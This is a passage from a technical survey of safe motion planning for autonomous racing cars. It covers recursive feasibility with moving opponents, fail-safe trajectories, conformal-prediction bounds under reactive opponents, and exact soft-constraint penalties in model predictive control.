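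Zhu notes that replanning reduces the harm from such mismatches but doesn't remove it. The planner can also estimate the opponent's aims from how the opponent drives, but must then allow for errors in the estimate. Computing time is another limit. Zhu found reports of two established game solvers running in real time for robot navigation, but only with three or fewer agents.

Slow planning can cause a vehicle to break its constraints. In Papuc's head-to-head drone races, a game-theoretic planner won more often than MPC planners that treated opponents as moving obstacles. But during one overtaking manoeuvre, its long solving times led the drone to violate its limits on speed and on distance from the track's centre line. A learned method that sped up the calculation kept much of the competitive advantage. The wins are good evidence that game-theoretic planning helps with tactics, but they don't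 show that a hard constraint can safely rely on a predicted opponent.

### Keeping a plan valid while opponents move

On a fixed track, the rest of the old plan stays valid after the vehicle makes the first move. With opponents, the planner predicts their motion again at every step, and the new prediction can invalidate the rest of the old plan.

Let $\mathcal{O}_{n|k}$ be the prediction set for time $n$ that the planner computes at time $k$. The old plan survives if the new sets lie inside the old ones,

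$$\mathcal{O}_{n|k+1}\subseteq\mathcal{O}_{n|k}\qquad\text{for all }n\ge k+1,$$

and if every plan ends in a safe set, where the car can stay indefinitely and which no opponent will enter. The old plan avoided the larger sets, so it also avoids the smaller ones, and the safe set supplies its last step, as the terminal set does on a fixed track.

*Safe Trajectory Tracking in Uncertain Environments* (Batkovic, Falcone and colleagues, 2020) proves recursive feasibility in this way for constraints that become known only while the controller is running. The car may still be outside the safe set at the end of the horizon, provided it can reach the set in a fixed number of further steps while meeting all the constraints. The proof assumes an exact model of the controlled system. The paper gives three numerical examples, including a robot arm avoiding an obstacle that wasn't known in advance.

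Reachable sets meet the nesting condition automatically, because the opponent's new state is one the old prediction allowed, and every state it can reach from there was already in the old set. Single predicted trajectories generally don't meet the condition. The table shows where a 600 kg leader is predicted to be one second after the first plan, measured from its position when that plan was made. The leader starts at 50 m/s, and the planner makes its second prediction 0.1 s after the first.

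| Prediction | First plan | Second plan, leader kept its speed | Second plan, leader braked fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed | 50.0 m | 50.0 m | 46.8 m |
| Rear end of the reachable set | 33.3 m | 36.5 m | 33.3 m |

If the leader brakes, the constant-speed prediction jumps back by more than 3 m in one step, which invalidates any plan that relied on those 3 m. The rear end of the reachable set, however, never moves backwards.

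HILEPP's prediction jumps further when two cars change places. While an opponent is level with the ego vehicle or behind it, the planner predicts that the opponent will brake fully. Once the opponent is ahead, the planner predicts constant speed. For a 600 kg car, this switch moves the predicted position after one second forward by almost 17 m, although the car itself may have moved only a few centimetres relative to the ego vehicle. The old plan may pass through the new position. This can happen during any overtaking manoeuvre and is a separate reason why HILEPP isn't recursively feasible with opponents.

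Sensor noise can also break the nesting. If the new measurement of an opponent's speed is less accurate than the old one, the new set may extend beyond the old set. When both sets are certain to contain the opponent, the planner can restore the nesting by using their intersection.

The planner also needs an assumption about cars that the sensors haven't detected, because these have no prediction set. Batkovic and colleagues propose keeping every plan within sensor range and always assuming that a new obstacle could appear at the edge of that range. For example, if a crest hides everything more than 60 m away and a stationary car could be just beyond that distance, the ego vehicle can approach at no more than about 44 m/s to be able to stop in time, given HILEPP's braking and a delay of 0.1 s.

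Successive terminal safe sets must also be compatible with each other. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* lists this as a separate condition for recursive feasibility, alongside predictions and sensor updates that are consistent with the real system. If a plan ends in a run-off area and another car then stops there, the ego vehicle no longer has a safe place to end its plan, even though its path is still clear.

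A real planner must also allow for its own model error, so it needs a tube around its plan as well as a set around each opponent. Soloperto and colleagues treated both together in a 2019 conference paper on robust MPC for uncertain nonlinear systems with moving obstacles, a paper cited in *MPC-based motion planning for non-holonomic systems in non-convex domains* (2025). The two margins add up, so a car that may be 2 m further forward than planned needs a gap of 42 m behind the braking leader instead of 40 m.

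### What standing still protects against

Batkovic and colleagues give a parked car as an example of a safe state, provided that it has stopped somewhere suitable, such as a parking lot or an emergency lane. They consider it safe because it "is not responsible for collisions with other road users". A pedestrian could still walk into the car, but for the proof to work, the designer has to program the planner to treat the car's position as one the pedestrian can't reach.

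The mathematics is correct, but the result covers only collisions that the ego vehicle would cause. A stationary car can't run into anyone, and the model leaves out collisions in which someone runs into it. This omission makes sense where others have time to avoid a parked car and are obliged to by law and custom.

On a race track, stopping can cause a collision. Suppose the ego vehicle brakes fully from 60 m/s, and one of the 2,000 kg opponents is behind it at the same speed with no room to steer around it. The ego vehicle stops in 104 m. The opponent needs 180 m, plus 6 m if it takes 0.1 s to react, so with that delay it must start at least 82 m behind to avoid a collision. RSS would hold the opponent responsible for keeping that distance.

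HILEPP's planner offers some protection here because it predicts the follower's motion under full braking and treats a stop as a violation if the follower would still hit the ego vehicle. But the prediction leaves out the follower's reaction time, so the planner accepts a gap of about 76 m. The obstacle constraint is also soft.

A racing team therefore needs a better safe set than "speed zero, anywhere on the track". The pit lane and some run-off areas may qualify, if the rules keep fast cars out of them. Where the car can't reach such a place, the safety guarantee has to include the rule that makes stopping safe, such as a warning signal that requires the cars behind to slow down. Without such a rule, the planner can guarantee only that the ego vehicle will not hit anyone else.

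### Fail-safe trajectories

A planner can use one prediction of its opponents for racing and another for safety. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) describes a driving system that plans two trajectories for every manoeuvre, an intended one and a fail-safe one. A separate check confirms that the fail-safe trajectory stays clear of every area the other road users could occupy under worst-case assumptions. If the intended trajectory fails or becomes too risky, the car can switch to the fail-safe one.

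In a racing planner, this could work as follows.

1. The solver computes an intended trajectory with the most likely prediction of the opponents and the learned policy's targets.
2. It also computes a fail-safe trajectory that begins with the same control, avoids every motion the rules permit, and ends in the safe set.
3. If both exist, the car applies the shared first control.
4. If the solver finds no such pair, the car follows the fail-safe trajectory from the previous step.

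The proof of recursive feasibility then has to hold only for the fail-safe trajectory. The intended trajectory may rely on a wrong prediction, because the car commits to only one control at a time and can always switch to the fail-safe one. This extends the principle of a predictive safety filter to opponents. Pek and Althoff proposed convex optimisation for the fail-safe part in *Fail-safe motion planning for online verification of autonomous vehicles using convex optimization*, which is cited in *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025). Solvers can reliably find the best solution of a convex problem, which matters because a fail-safe trajectory must be ready at every step.

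An ego vehicle that plans a fail-safe trajectory still has to stay about 40 m behind the braking leader, because with a smaller gap no trajectory avoids a collision if the leader brakes fully. Cars side by side need a rule that confines each of them to part of the track. If the opponent may swerve across the full width at any moment, the ego vehicle has no fail-safe trajectory beside it and must not pull alongside.

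Because the safety argument rests on the fail-safe constraints, the designer can use riskier predictions in the cost function. Zhu trained a neural network on solutions of racing games to estimate how good a position is, and used it to score the end of each plan. A slower 1:10-scale car with this network won all five races against a faster car that simply maximised its progress. When the faster car had the network and the slower one did not, the faster car won all five. If such a network misjudges an opponent, the ego vehicle may lose a place, but a valid fail-safe trajectory still keeps it from causing a collision as long as the opponent obeys the rules.

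## Using statistical predictions of opponents that react

A fail-safe trajectory has to allow for every move the rules permit an opponent, although the opponent will probably use only a few of them. If a planner has data from earlier races, it can leave more room for overtaking by avoiding only the places where the opponent is likely to be. The guarantee then holds with a stated probability, and only while opponents respond as they did in the data.

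### Chance constraints

The chance constraints of stochastic MPC can also apply to the distance from an opponent. Let $p_i$ be the ego vehicle's planned position $i$ steps ahead, $y_i$ the opponent's real position at that time, and $d$ the distance that keeps the two cars apart. The constraint is then

$$\mathbb{P}\big(\|p_i-y_i\|\ge d\big)\ge 1-\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the accepted risk. Solvers can't easily handle a probability inside a constraint. Designers therefore usually compute a prediction set that contains $y_i$ with probability $1-\alpha$, and keep the ego vehicle at least $d$ away from every point in it.

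Suppose the predictor puts an opponent on the centre line, with a normally distributed sideways error of standard deviation $s$. To pass on the left, the ego vehicle's planned lateral position $n_i$ must satisfy

$$n_i\ge d+z\,s,$$

where $z$ is 1.64 for a probability of 95% and 3.09 for 99.9%. With the 3.56 m that the covering shapes need and $s=0.5$ m, the limit is 4.4 m at 95% and 5.1 m at 99.9%. The corridor to the 7 m track edge shrinks from 3.44 m to 2.6 m or 1.9 m. If $s$ is 1 m, only 35 cm remain at 99.9%.

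When the error has two dimensions, the forbidden region grows around an ellipse. For a normal distribution with mean $\mu_i$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_i$, the set

$$\{y:(y-\mu_i)^\top\Sigma_i^{-1}(y-\mu_i)\le-2\ln\alpha\}$$

contains the opponent with probability $1-\alpha$. It extends 2.4 standard deviations from the mean for 95% and 3.7 for 99.9%. All these numbers depend on the predictor reporting the right covariance and on the errors being normally distributed.

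### A Gaussian-process model of a blocking opponent

*A Gaussian Process Model for Opponent Prediction in Autonomous Racing* (Zhu, Busch and colleagues, 2022) estimates such a covariance from earlier races. Its Gaussian process predicts how an opponent's state will change over one time step. The inputs include the gap between the cars, their speeds and headings, and the curvature of the track ahead. The training set has 5,000 data points from simulated races against an opponent that tries to block by matching the ego vehicle's lateral position.

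To predict more than one step ahead, the method draws a random change from the one-step model, adds it to the opponent's state and repeats. The ego vehicle's current plan is an input at every step, so the prediction includes the opponent's reaction to that plan. Ten futures sampled this way give a mean and a covariance for each step, which the planner uses to enlarge the opponent's ellipse. Computing ten futures of ten steps each took 45 ms on a graphics card.

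In simulated races, a car using this predictor won about as often as cars using predictors based on vehicle dynamics and optimal control, and kept the race safe up to three times as often. The predictor also did much better than a baseline MPC predictor on physical 1:10-scale cars at about 2.8 m/s. These results are good evidence that a learned estimate of uncertainty helps against an opponent like the one in the training data.

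The ellipses have not been shown to contain the opponent with the stated probability. A standard deviation estimated from ten samples is typically off by about a quarter. The method also draws a new error at every step, which treats the errors as independent. Ten independent errors of equal size typically add up to about three times one error, but if the model's predictions are wrong in the same way at every step, they add up to ten times one error.

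The model also assumes that the opponent's policy stays the same. If an opponent switches between a few known policies, Zhu and colleagues suggest a separate model for each. The ego vehicle also drives differently in a real race than in the training races, because its planner received the opponent's true plan in training and has only the prediction in a real race.

### Risk per step, per plan and per race

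If the risk of failure at each of HILEPP's 50 planned steps is 5%, the risk over the whole plan can be anything from 5% to 100%. It is 5% if the failures at every step happen in the same possible futures, and 92% if the steps are independent. A designer can keep the total risk to at most 5%, however the steps depend on each other, by limiting each step to an equal share of 0.1%.

The car makes 6,000 plans in a ten-minute race. If each prediction has a 5% chance of failing somewhere along its horizon, about 300 will fail. Most of these failures won't cause a crash, because the car drives only the first 0.1 s of each plan and the opponent may move away from the car. But even a failure late in the horizon matters, because it can leave the planner with no valid plan at the next step. The risk per plan therefore doesn't convert directly into a risk of crashing. Dividing a 5% risk for the whole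 race equally among the plans would allow each plan a risk of 1 in 120,000.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns any predictor's past errors into a bound without assuming that the errors follow a particular distribution, such as a normal one.

1. Train the predictor and then leave it unchanged.
2. Record $N$ calibration runs that played no part in the training. From each run, compute one score, such as the distance between the opponent's predicted and real positions one second ahead.
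3. Sort the scores and take the one with rank $k=\lceil(N+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call it $q$.
4. In the next run, require $\|p_i-\hat y_i\|\ge d+q$, where $\hat y_i$ is the predicted position.

With 99 runs and a coverage of 95%, $k$ is 95, so the bound $q$ is the 95th smallest error. If the new run is drawn in the same way as the others, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors. With probability 95%, it is among the 95 smallest and therefore doesn't exceed $q$. The real distance is then at least $d$ by the triangle inequality.

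If 50 steps share a 5% risk equally, each step needs 99.9% coverage. With fewer than 999 runs, the rank $k$ is then larger than $N$ and the method returns an infinite bound. Even with 999 runs, the bound at each step is the largest error recorded there, so one unusual run can determine it.

Scoring the whole plan at once needs far less data. If $e_i$ is the error at step $i$, the score can be

$$\max_{i}\frac{e_i}{w_i},$$

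where the weights $w_i$ grow with the distance ahead. The bound at step $i$ is then $q\,w_i$, and 99 runs are enough for 95% over all 50 steps together. The designer has to choose the weights without looking at the calibration runs. The same device covers several opponents or a whole race, if the score is the largest weighted error among all opponents or over all plans. Each race then supplies only one score, so 99 scores take 99 races.

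The guaranteed 95% coverage is an average over all possible calibration sets. About one in twenty sets of 99 runs gives a true coverage below 91%. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) uses a stricter rule for choosing the rank. For 99 runs, the rule selects the 98th smallest error, which gives at least 95% coverage with at least 95% confidence.

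A poor predictor leaves the bound valid but too large to be useful. Under HILEPP's full-braking prediction, a 600 kg follower that keeps its speed is almost 17 m from its predicted position after one second, and a circle of that radius blocks the entire 14 m width of the track. A designer using conformal prediction therefore needs a predictor that estimates what followers actually do. Separate scores for errors along and across the track would also help, because a car that arrives late doesn't need more room to its sides.

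### How the ego vehicle's driving changes the errors

The ranking argument requires the calibration runs and the new run to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Independent runs under the same conditions are exchangeable, but 99 successive plans from one race are not, because an error at one moment makes a similar error likely 0.1 s later.

Opponents that react to the ego vehicle break exchangeability. The designer collects prediction errors while the ego vehicle drives with one safety margin, computes a bound on them and puts it into the planner. The ego vehicle now leaves more room, the opponents respond to the new driving, and the prediction errors no longer follow the same distribution as the calibration data. Collecting new data gives a new bound, which changes the driving again.

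For example, suppose an opponent moves further across the track to defend when the ego vehicle swings out wider. If the planner uses a margin of $r$ metres, let the true 95% error bound be

$$T(r)=0.5+0.4\,r.$$

Calibrating without a margin gives a bound of 0.5 m. When the planner uses 0.5 m as its margin, the true bound rises to 0.7 m, and when it uses 0.7 m, the true bound rises to 0.78 m. The margin is too small until it reaches 0.83 m, where it equals the true bound. If the opponent instead gives way when the ego vehicle leaves more room, the old bound might be too large.

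Training a policy to block or overtake has the same effect, usually much more strongly. The reward favours manoeuvres that opponents have to respond to, so training leads the policy into situations where their behaviour depends most on the ego vehicle. Prediction errors recorded before HILEPP's million training steps would be a poor guide to the errors in races after them. Freezing the network after training and then calibrating helps, but the new margin still changes how the planner carries out the network's targets.

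### Allowing for the policy change in advance

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, start with a margin large enough to be safe and reduce it in rounds. In each round, the vehicle drives many times with the current policy $\pi_j$, and the designer computes the conformal bound $q_j$. The next margin must satisfy

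$$r_{j+1}\ge q_j+\beta\,\|\pi_{j+1}-\pi_j\|,$$

where the last factor is the largest change in any control. The constant $\beta$ limits how far opponents can deviate from their earlier motion per unit of that change.

The new policy depends on the new margin, so $r_{j+1}$ effectively appears on both sides. If the planner's controls change by at most $L_U$ per metre of margin, it is enough to replace the last term by $\kappa\,|r_{j+1}-r_j|$ with $\kappa=\beta L_U$. When the measured bound is no larger than the current margin, the smallest safe choice is

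$$r_{j+1}=\frac{q_j+\kappa r_j}{1+\kappa}.$$

The table applies this rule to the defending opponent, with $\kappa=0.4$ and a first margin of 2 m. It ignores sampling error.

| Round | Margin, plain recalibration | True bound | Margin, robust rule | True bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 m | 0.50 m | 2.00 m | 1.30 m |
| 1 | 0.50 m | 0.70 m | 1.50 m | 1.10 m |
| 2 | 0.70 m | 0.78 m | 1.21 m | 0.99 m |
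| 3 | 0.78 m | 0.81 m | 1.05 m | 0.92 m |
| 4 | 0.81 m | 0.82 m | 0.96 m | 0.88 m |

Both columns of margins approach 0.83 m, but only the robust rule is safe on the way there.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that each new policy avoids collisions with probability at least $1-\alpha$, with confidence at least $1-\delta$ over the calibration data, if the planner finds a valid plan. The main assumption is that the motion of the ego vehicle and the opponents changes at a limited rate as the state and controls change. The constant $\beta$ follows from these rates, but it can become very large. One of its factors sums the growth of the opponent's own deviations over the horizon. Over 50 steps, the sum is 50 if deviations don't grow and 209 if they grow by 5% a step. A designer can estimate $\beta$ from data instead, but the guarantee then depends on the accuracy of the estimate.

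In racing, a defender may break this assumption. If the defender blocks the left when the ego vehicle is slightly to the left and the right when the ego vehicle is slightly to the right, a tiny change in the ego vehicle's controls can move the defender by several metres, which no finite $\beta$ covers. The proof also applies to a vehicle that carries out one fixed sequence of controls, whereas a racing planner chooses a new sequence every 0.1 s.

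Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tested the method in two simulations with a coverage target of 90%. In one, a car passes a pedestrian who moves away from it, and the predictor does not model this reaction. With 1,000 runs per round, the margin settled at about 0.78 m and coverage stayed at the target. Plain recalibration left the pedestrian outside the predicted region in almost every early run. A bound calibrated only once, of about 0.54 m, also gave coverage close to zero. These figures overstate the danger to a pedestrian who leaves the region by stepping away from the car, but a racing driver who defends a position moves into the ego vehicle's path.

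In the other simulation, a quadcopter flew among five others. The first round gave a bound of 1.31 m. With a starting margin of 8 m and $\kappa=0.6$, the rule gives $(1.31+0.6\times8)/1.6\approx3.8$ m for the next round, and the margin fell to about 1 m after five rounds. The convergence theorem requires $\kappa$ below one third because the margin may have to grow again and can then overshoot. Any $\kappa$ below one is enough while the margin only shrinks, which probably explains why the experiment converged with $\kappa=0.6$.

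None of the compared methods caused a collision in the quadcopter test, because the other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions themselves. The test therefore provides little evidence about safety among competitors. The method computes a separate 90% bound for each of the five neighbours and uses the largest. This procedure alone guarantees only 50% coverage for all five neighbours together, although the measured coverage stayed above 90%.

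For a policy trained by RL, the change in margin doesn't determine the change in controls, so the formula with $\kappa$ doesn't apply. A designer would have to limit how much each training update can change the controls and add $\beta$ times that limit to the bound.

### Recalibrating until the bound settles

*Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) repeats the loop until the bound hardly changes. The MPC planner starts without a margin. After each round, it moves its bound most of the way to the newly measured one, which damps sudden changes.

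The convergence theorem assumes that a change in the distribution of trajectories changes the bound by at most $L_{\mathrm{CP}}$ times as much, and that a change in the bound changes the distribution by at most $L_{\mathrm{MPC}}$ times as much. If the product of these two factors is below one, each round shrinks the remaining difference, and the process converges to a single fixed point. In the defending example, each round multiplies the difference by 0.4. The coverage guarantee applies only at the fixed point, not to the runs before it. Those runs are harmless in a simulator, but on a track each one could damage a car.

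The table shows results for two and three simulated vehicles crossing each other's paths. The accepted failure rate for predictions was 15% with two vehicles and 10% with three. The single calibration used 1,000 runs, and the repeated ones used four rounds of 250.

| Vehicles and method | Runs with a collision | Predictions outside the bound | Runs that reached the goal safely |
|---|---|---|---|
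| Two, no margin | 43.0% | – | 57.0% |
| Two, calibrated once | 0.0% | 0.3% | 90.5% |
| Two, recalibrated | 0.5% | 12.4% | 96.5% |
| Two, recalibrated with a retrained predictor | 1.5% | 4.1% | 97.0% |
| Three, no margin | 35.2% | – | 24.5% |
| Three, calibrated once | 2.3% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| Three, recalibrated | 1.0% | 11.0% | 87.5% |
| Three, recalibrated with a retrained predictor | 0.0% | 7.1% | 97.0% |

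A single calibration was too cautious with two vehicles and sometimes led to a deadlock. With three vehicles, which all used a margin, it was too optimistic, missing four times as many predictions as allowed. It is therefore hard to guess whether a single calibration will be too cautious or too optimistic. Retraining the predictor in every round gave the best results overall.

The evidence for the guarantee itself is weaker. With three vehicles, the miss rate under recalibration alone was still slightly above the target. The guarantee is also stricter than what the table measures, because for each number of steps ahead it limits the share of runs that contain any miss. A miss rate of 12.4% over all predictions suggests that more than 15% of the runs contained a miss. Binny and Dixit report that with three vehicles the bounds started to change again when they continued the recalibration, so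 the fixed point was unstable. Under the theorem's assumptions, it would have been stable apart from sampling noise.

### A separate bound for each kind of situation

*Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) seeks bounds that hold whatever the policy does, rather than following the policy as it changes. It divides all combinations of states and planned controls into regions and computes a conformal bound for each. A new policy may visit some regions more often than the old one, but the errors within a small region should stay similar.

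The theorem assumes that the distribution of errors changes gradually within a region, so that the probability of any event differs between two situations by at most $L_R$ times the distance between them. A designer who accepts a risk of $\gamma$ then uses the bound for a coverage of $1-\gamma+L_R\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the diameter of the region. For example, with a 5% risk and $L_R\Delta=0.04$, the planner must use the 99% bound. If $L_R\Delta$ reaches 0.05, the region is too large for any guarantee at that risk.

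This approach suits a learned policy well because the proof holds for any way of driving within the regions. However, opponents must still respond to the same situation as they did before, and there is no bound when the policy enters a region without data. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a pedestrian's sudden switch from yielding to crossing sharply changes the distribution, which requires a larger $L_R$ or a finer division.

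The division also requires many samples. Splitting six quantities, such as the two gaps between the cars and each car's speed and heading, into ten intervals each makes a million regions. A 99% bound requires at least 99 samples in each region, or about 100 million in total. Including planned controls would add more dimensions.

The bounds change abruptly when a plan crosses from one region to another, and ordinary solvers can't handle these jumps. The planner therefore holds the bounds fixed while it optimises, looks up the bounds for the resulting plan, and optimises again. If the new bounds rule out the latest plan, the planner returns the previous one.

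Wang and colleagues simulated a car at a pedestrian crossing, with 200,000 calibration samples, an accepted risk of 15% per step and 200 test runs. The comparison method, adaptive conformal prediction, adjusts its bound as misses occur. This controls the long-run average of misses, but the bound adjusts only after the behaviour has changed.

| Pedestrians | Success, region-wise bounds | Success, adaptive bounds | Average speed, region-wise | Average speed, adaptive |
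|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 97.0% | 12.5 m/s | 9.6 m/s |
| 5 | 99.5% | 92.5% | 8.4 m/s | 7.0 m/s |
| 9 | 100% | 93.5% | 7.4 m/s | 6.4 m/s |

In a second set of tests, with wind resistance in the vehicle model, both methods succeeded in every run and the region-wise planner was again faster.

The success rates are far better than the theorem guarantees. A risk of 15% at each of ten steps adds up to more than 100%, so the theorem gives no guarantee for a whole plan. The most direct evidence for the allowance is that the car hit someone in about 3.5% of runs without it ($L_R=0$), but in only 0.3% with a large enough $L_R$. Making the regions larger also led to more collisions, because the many samples from slow driving hid the larger errors at high speed. Planning took about 100 ms, which is the entire time between two plans in HILEPP.

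### Teams of robots

Cherenson and Panagou extend the robust update to teams of robots that have no central computer. Each class of robot has its own margin, and neighbours exchange messages to find the right ranked score. Because robots in the same mission influence each other, their errors aren't independent, so the method combines each class's scores into one score per mission. The same reasoning applies to a race against three opponents, where 99 races provide 99 independent scores, not 297.

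The theorem requires independent missions, an initial margin that is already safe, and a known coefficient that limits how much a change in the margins can raise a mission's score. In the main test, six simulated drones of two classes carried a load together, and the margins covered the error in each drone's lifting force. Cherenson and Panagou derived coefficients of 0.106 and 0.324 from the drones' equations, and no measured sensitivity exceeded them. After five rounds of 500 missions, coverage was 99.9% for one class and 96.1% for the other, against a target of 90%. The average of the largest position errors fell from 10.5 cm with no margin to 7.7 cm, while the typical error rose slightly.

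These drones cooperate, and their designer knows the software in all of them. A racing team can't derive such a coefficient for a rival whose software is secret. A race organiser could make this possible by limiting how sharply a defending car may respond, just as it could set a maximum braking rate.

### Choosing a method for a racing planner

| Method | Assumption behind the guarantee | What the probability covers | Guarantee during recalibration |
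|---|---|---|---|
| Robust update, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues | Opponents respond at a limited, known rate, and the first margin is safe | One whole run | Yes |
| Fixed point, Binny and Dixit | Every round shrinks the change in behaviour | One whole run, separately for each number of steps ahead | No |
| Regions, Wang and colleagues | Errors change gradually within a region, at a known rate | One step of one plan | Not needed while opponents respond as before |
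| Team version, Cherenson and Panagou | A known sensitivity, independent missions, and a safe first margin | One mission, separately for each class of robot | Yes |

The robust update best suits calibration on a real track, because it starts from a safe margin and its guarantee covers every round. Recalibration towards a fixed point is simpler when simulated runs take little compute and the simulated opponents are realistic, and a final batch of fresh runs can check the coverage. Region-wise bounds suit a policy that is still learning, if a few quantities describe each encounter well enough.

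None of the four methods ensures recursive feasibility, because a new 95% region need not lie inside the old one.

All four methods also assume that opponents respond to the ego vehicle in a fixed way. A rival team can change that response by updating its software between races or by training a policy against recordings of the ego vehicle. Such an opponent may learn that the ego vehicle leaves a gap when a certain move is rare, and then make that move often. The 5% of cases outside the prediction set then no longer occur by chance. Statistical sets are therefore safer when used to guide the intended trajectory, with a fail-safe trajectory as backup.

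## Solving the problem in time: soft constraints, solver failures and time steps

A fail-safe trajectory protects the car only if the computer finds it in time. Proofs of recursive feasibility and robustness apply to the exact solution of the planning problem, but the solver may stop before it has converged or find no plan at all. If it does return a plan, the plan may exceed a limit that is enforced only by a penalty, or allow a collision between the time steps at which constraints are checked.

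### When a penalty works like a hard limit

Hard limits on the state can leave a planner without any solution. If a gust of wind pushes the car 1 cm over the track edge, every plan that starts from there breaks the constraint. *Gauss-Newton Runge-Kutta Integration for Efficient Discretization of Optimal Control Problems* (2023) therefore advises against hard state constraints and describes the usual remedy, which HILEPP also uses. A limit $g(x)\le0$ becomes $g(x)\le s$ with a slack variable $s\ge0$, and the cost grows by

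$$\sigma_1 s+\sigma_2 s^2.$$

The penalty is exact if the softened problem has the same solutions as the hard one whenever the hard one is feasible, so the slack is zero unless no valid plan exists. *Embedded Online Optimization for Model Predictive Control at Megahertz Rates* (Jerez, Goulart and colleagues, 2013) gives the condition for convex problems that the linear weight $\sigma_1$ must be greater than the largest Lagrange multiplier of the softened constraints. A multiplier is the rate at which the minimum value of the objective would fall if the designer relaxed that limit. With a weight above this rate, exceeding the limit adds more to the objective than it removes.

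A purely quadratic penalty is not exact because its slope is zero at the limit, so a tiny violation adds almost nothing to the objective. HILEPP penalises excess speed and excess heading this way, with a linear weight of zero for both. In the earlier example with a target of 70 m/s, a limit of 60 m/s and a tracking weight of 100, the multiplier is $2\times100\times10=2{,}000$. The table shows how far the planned speed exceeds the limit.

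| Penalty weight | Excess speed, quadratic penalty | Excess speed, linear penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (HILEPP's quadratic weight) | 5.0 m/s | 9.5 m/s |
| 1,000 | 0.91 m/s | 5.0 m/s |
| 2,000 | 0.48 m/s | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 m/s | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 m/s | 0 |

*Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (2026) gives examples of the same pattern. Designers still use quadratic penalties because solvers handle smooth functions more easily. *Learning Model Predictive Control for Competitive Autonomous Racing* (2020), for instance, uses a smoother penalty than a purely linear one for the track edges and the terminal constraint.

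The right linear weight is hard to find because the multipliers change with the car's state. Jerez and colleagues note that the weight must exceed the largest multiplier over all feasible starting states, which is generally unknown, so designers tune the weight instead. *Receding-horizon Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Hard Input Constraints* (2015) warns that if the weight is made very large, the solver can eventually no longer distinguish changes in the original objective numerically. HILEPP uses a single obstacle slack per time step for all opponents, so the weight on that slack has to exceed the sum of the opponents' multipliers.

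A soft-constraint weight that works in the tests may fail elsewhere. *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (2026) compares soft and hard comfort limits in heating and cooling control. The best weight on the training buildings matched the hard limit to within 0.2%. On 48 other buildings, the same weight scored 3.9% worse than the hard limit, and 11.6% worse in Phoenix.

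A learned policy that sets the planner's cost weights, as in HILEPP-II, changes the multipliers while the car is driving. Hartmann and Naghizadeh (2026), in *From Self-Play RL to Constrained Control*, limit this effect by making the tracking and control weights at each planned step add up to one. The policy can still weight some steps more heavily than others, but the factor it uses to do so also multiplies the slack penalty. Hartmann and Naghizadeh say this keeps a fixed penalty above the multipliers in practice, which is weaker than a proof.

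They trained this planner to imitate driving networks that had learned by RL, and tested it in simulation. With the smaller network, the combined rate of collisions and leaving the road fell from 0.245 to 0.180 on one set of maps. With the larger network, the rate barely changed on those maps (0.052 and 0.053), but fell from 0.059 to 0.046 on scenes from a dataset that neither training stage had used. The constraints helped most where the network drove badly, but they did not prevent all crashes.

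### When driving through a car costs less than stopping

The theorem about exact penalties requires a convex problem, and avoiding an obstacle is not convex. HILEPP's published weights show why this matters. Suppose stationary cars block the track about 110 m ahead and the ego vehicle is travelling at 60 m/s, which is also the policy's target speed. The ego vehicle can just stop in time, so a valid plan exists.

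Over the 5 s horizon, that plan costs about 11 million, mostly because the planned speed is far below the target. A plan that drives through one of the cars at full speed and brakes afterwards costs about 5 million. The slack accounts for only about 2 million of this, because at 60 m/s just one or two of the planned positions lie well inside the forbidden ellipse. These figures ignore air and rolling resistance and assume that the ellipse correctly covers both cars.

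So the plan with the lowest cost is a crash, even though the linear obstacle weight is a million. A solver that starts from a stopping plan would probably keep it, because moving slightly into the ellipse raises the cost steeply. But if a car spins into the path of an existing plan, the solver starts from a trajectory that already passes through the obstacle. Raising both obstacle weights tenfold would give stopping the lower cost in this example, but a higher speed target would reduce that advantage. A designer could check for this problem by comparing the cost of the best valid plan with the cost of driving through an obstacle, over the full range of targets the policy may choose.

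### Plans from a solver that stopped early

Reiter and colleagues run HILEPP's solver with real-time iterations, which take one optimisation step per plan instead of iterating until the solution stops changing. Each step replaces the nonlinear equations with linear approximations around the previous plan. This works well when successive problems are similar, but a learned policy may change its targets abruptly.

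Suppose the old plan has a speed of 20 m/s and a steering angle of 0.034 rad at some point, which gives a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s². The policy then asks for more speed, and the new plan has 25 m/s and 0.051 rad there. According to the linear approximation, each change adds 2 m/s², so the total is exactly the permitted 8 m/s². The real formula gives

$$\frac{25^2\times\tan(0.051)}{3.4}\approx9.4\text{ m/s}^2.$$

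The slack for this constraint is zero because the solver measures it against the approximation. The planned states also obey only a linear version of the vehicle model. HILEPP sends these states to the tracking controller, which may therefore receive a path that the car couldn't drive under HILEPP's own vehicle model. Further iterations would usually remove both errors, if there is time for them.

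Conversely, *Linearized Gaussian Processes for Fast Data-driven Model Predictive Control* (2018) notes that the simplified problem may have no solution even though the original one does, often in the early iterations. A report of infeasibility therefore doesn't prove that the car has no safe options left.

For some problems, designers can calculate in advance how many iterations are enough. Jerez and colleagues describe a gradient method for linear models with limits only on the controls. If the problem's condition number, which measures how unevenly the cost curves in different directions, is 100, each iteration shrinks the bound on the error by at least 10%, so after 66 iterations the bound is at most a thousandth of its initial value. Adding limits on the state, such as track edges, makes a key step of this method as hard as the original problem.

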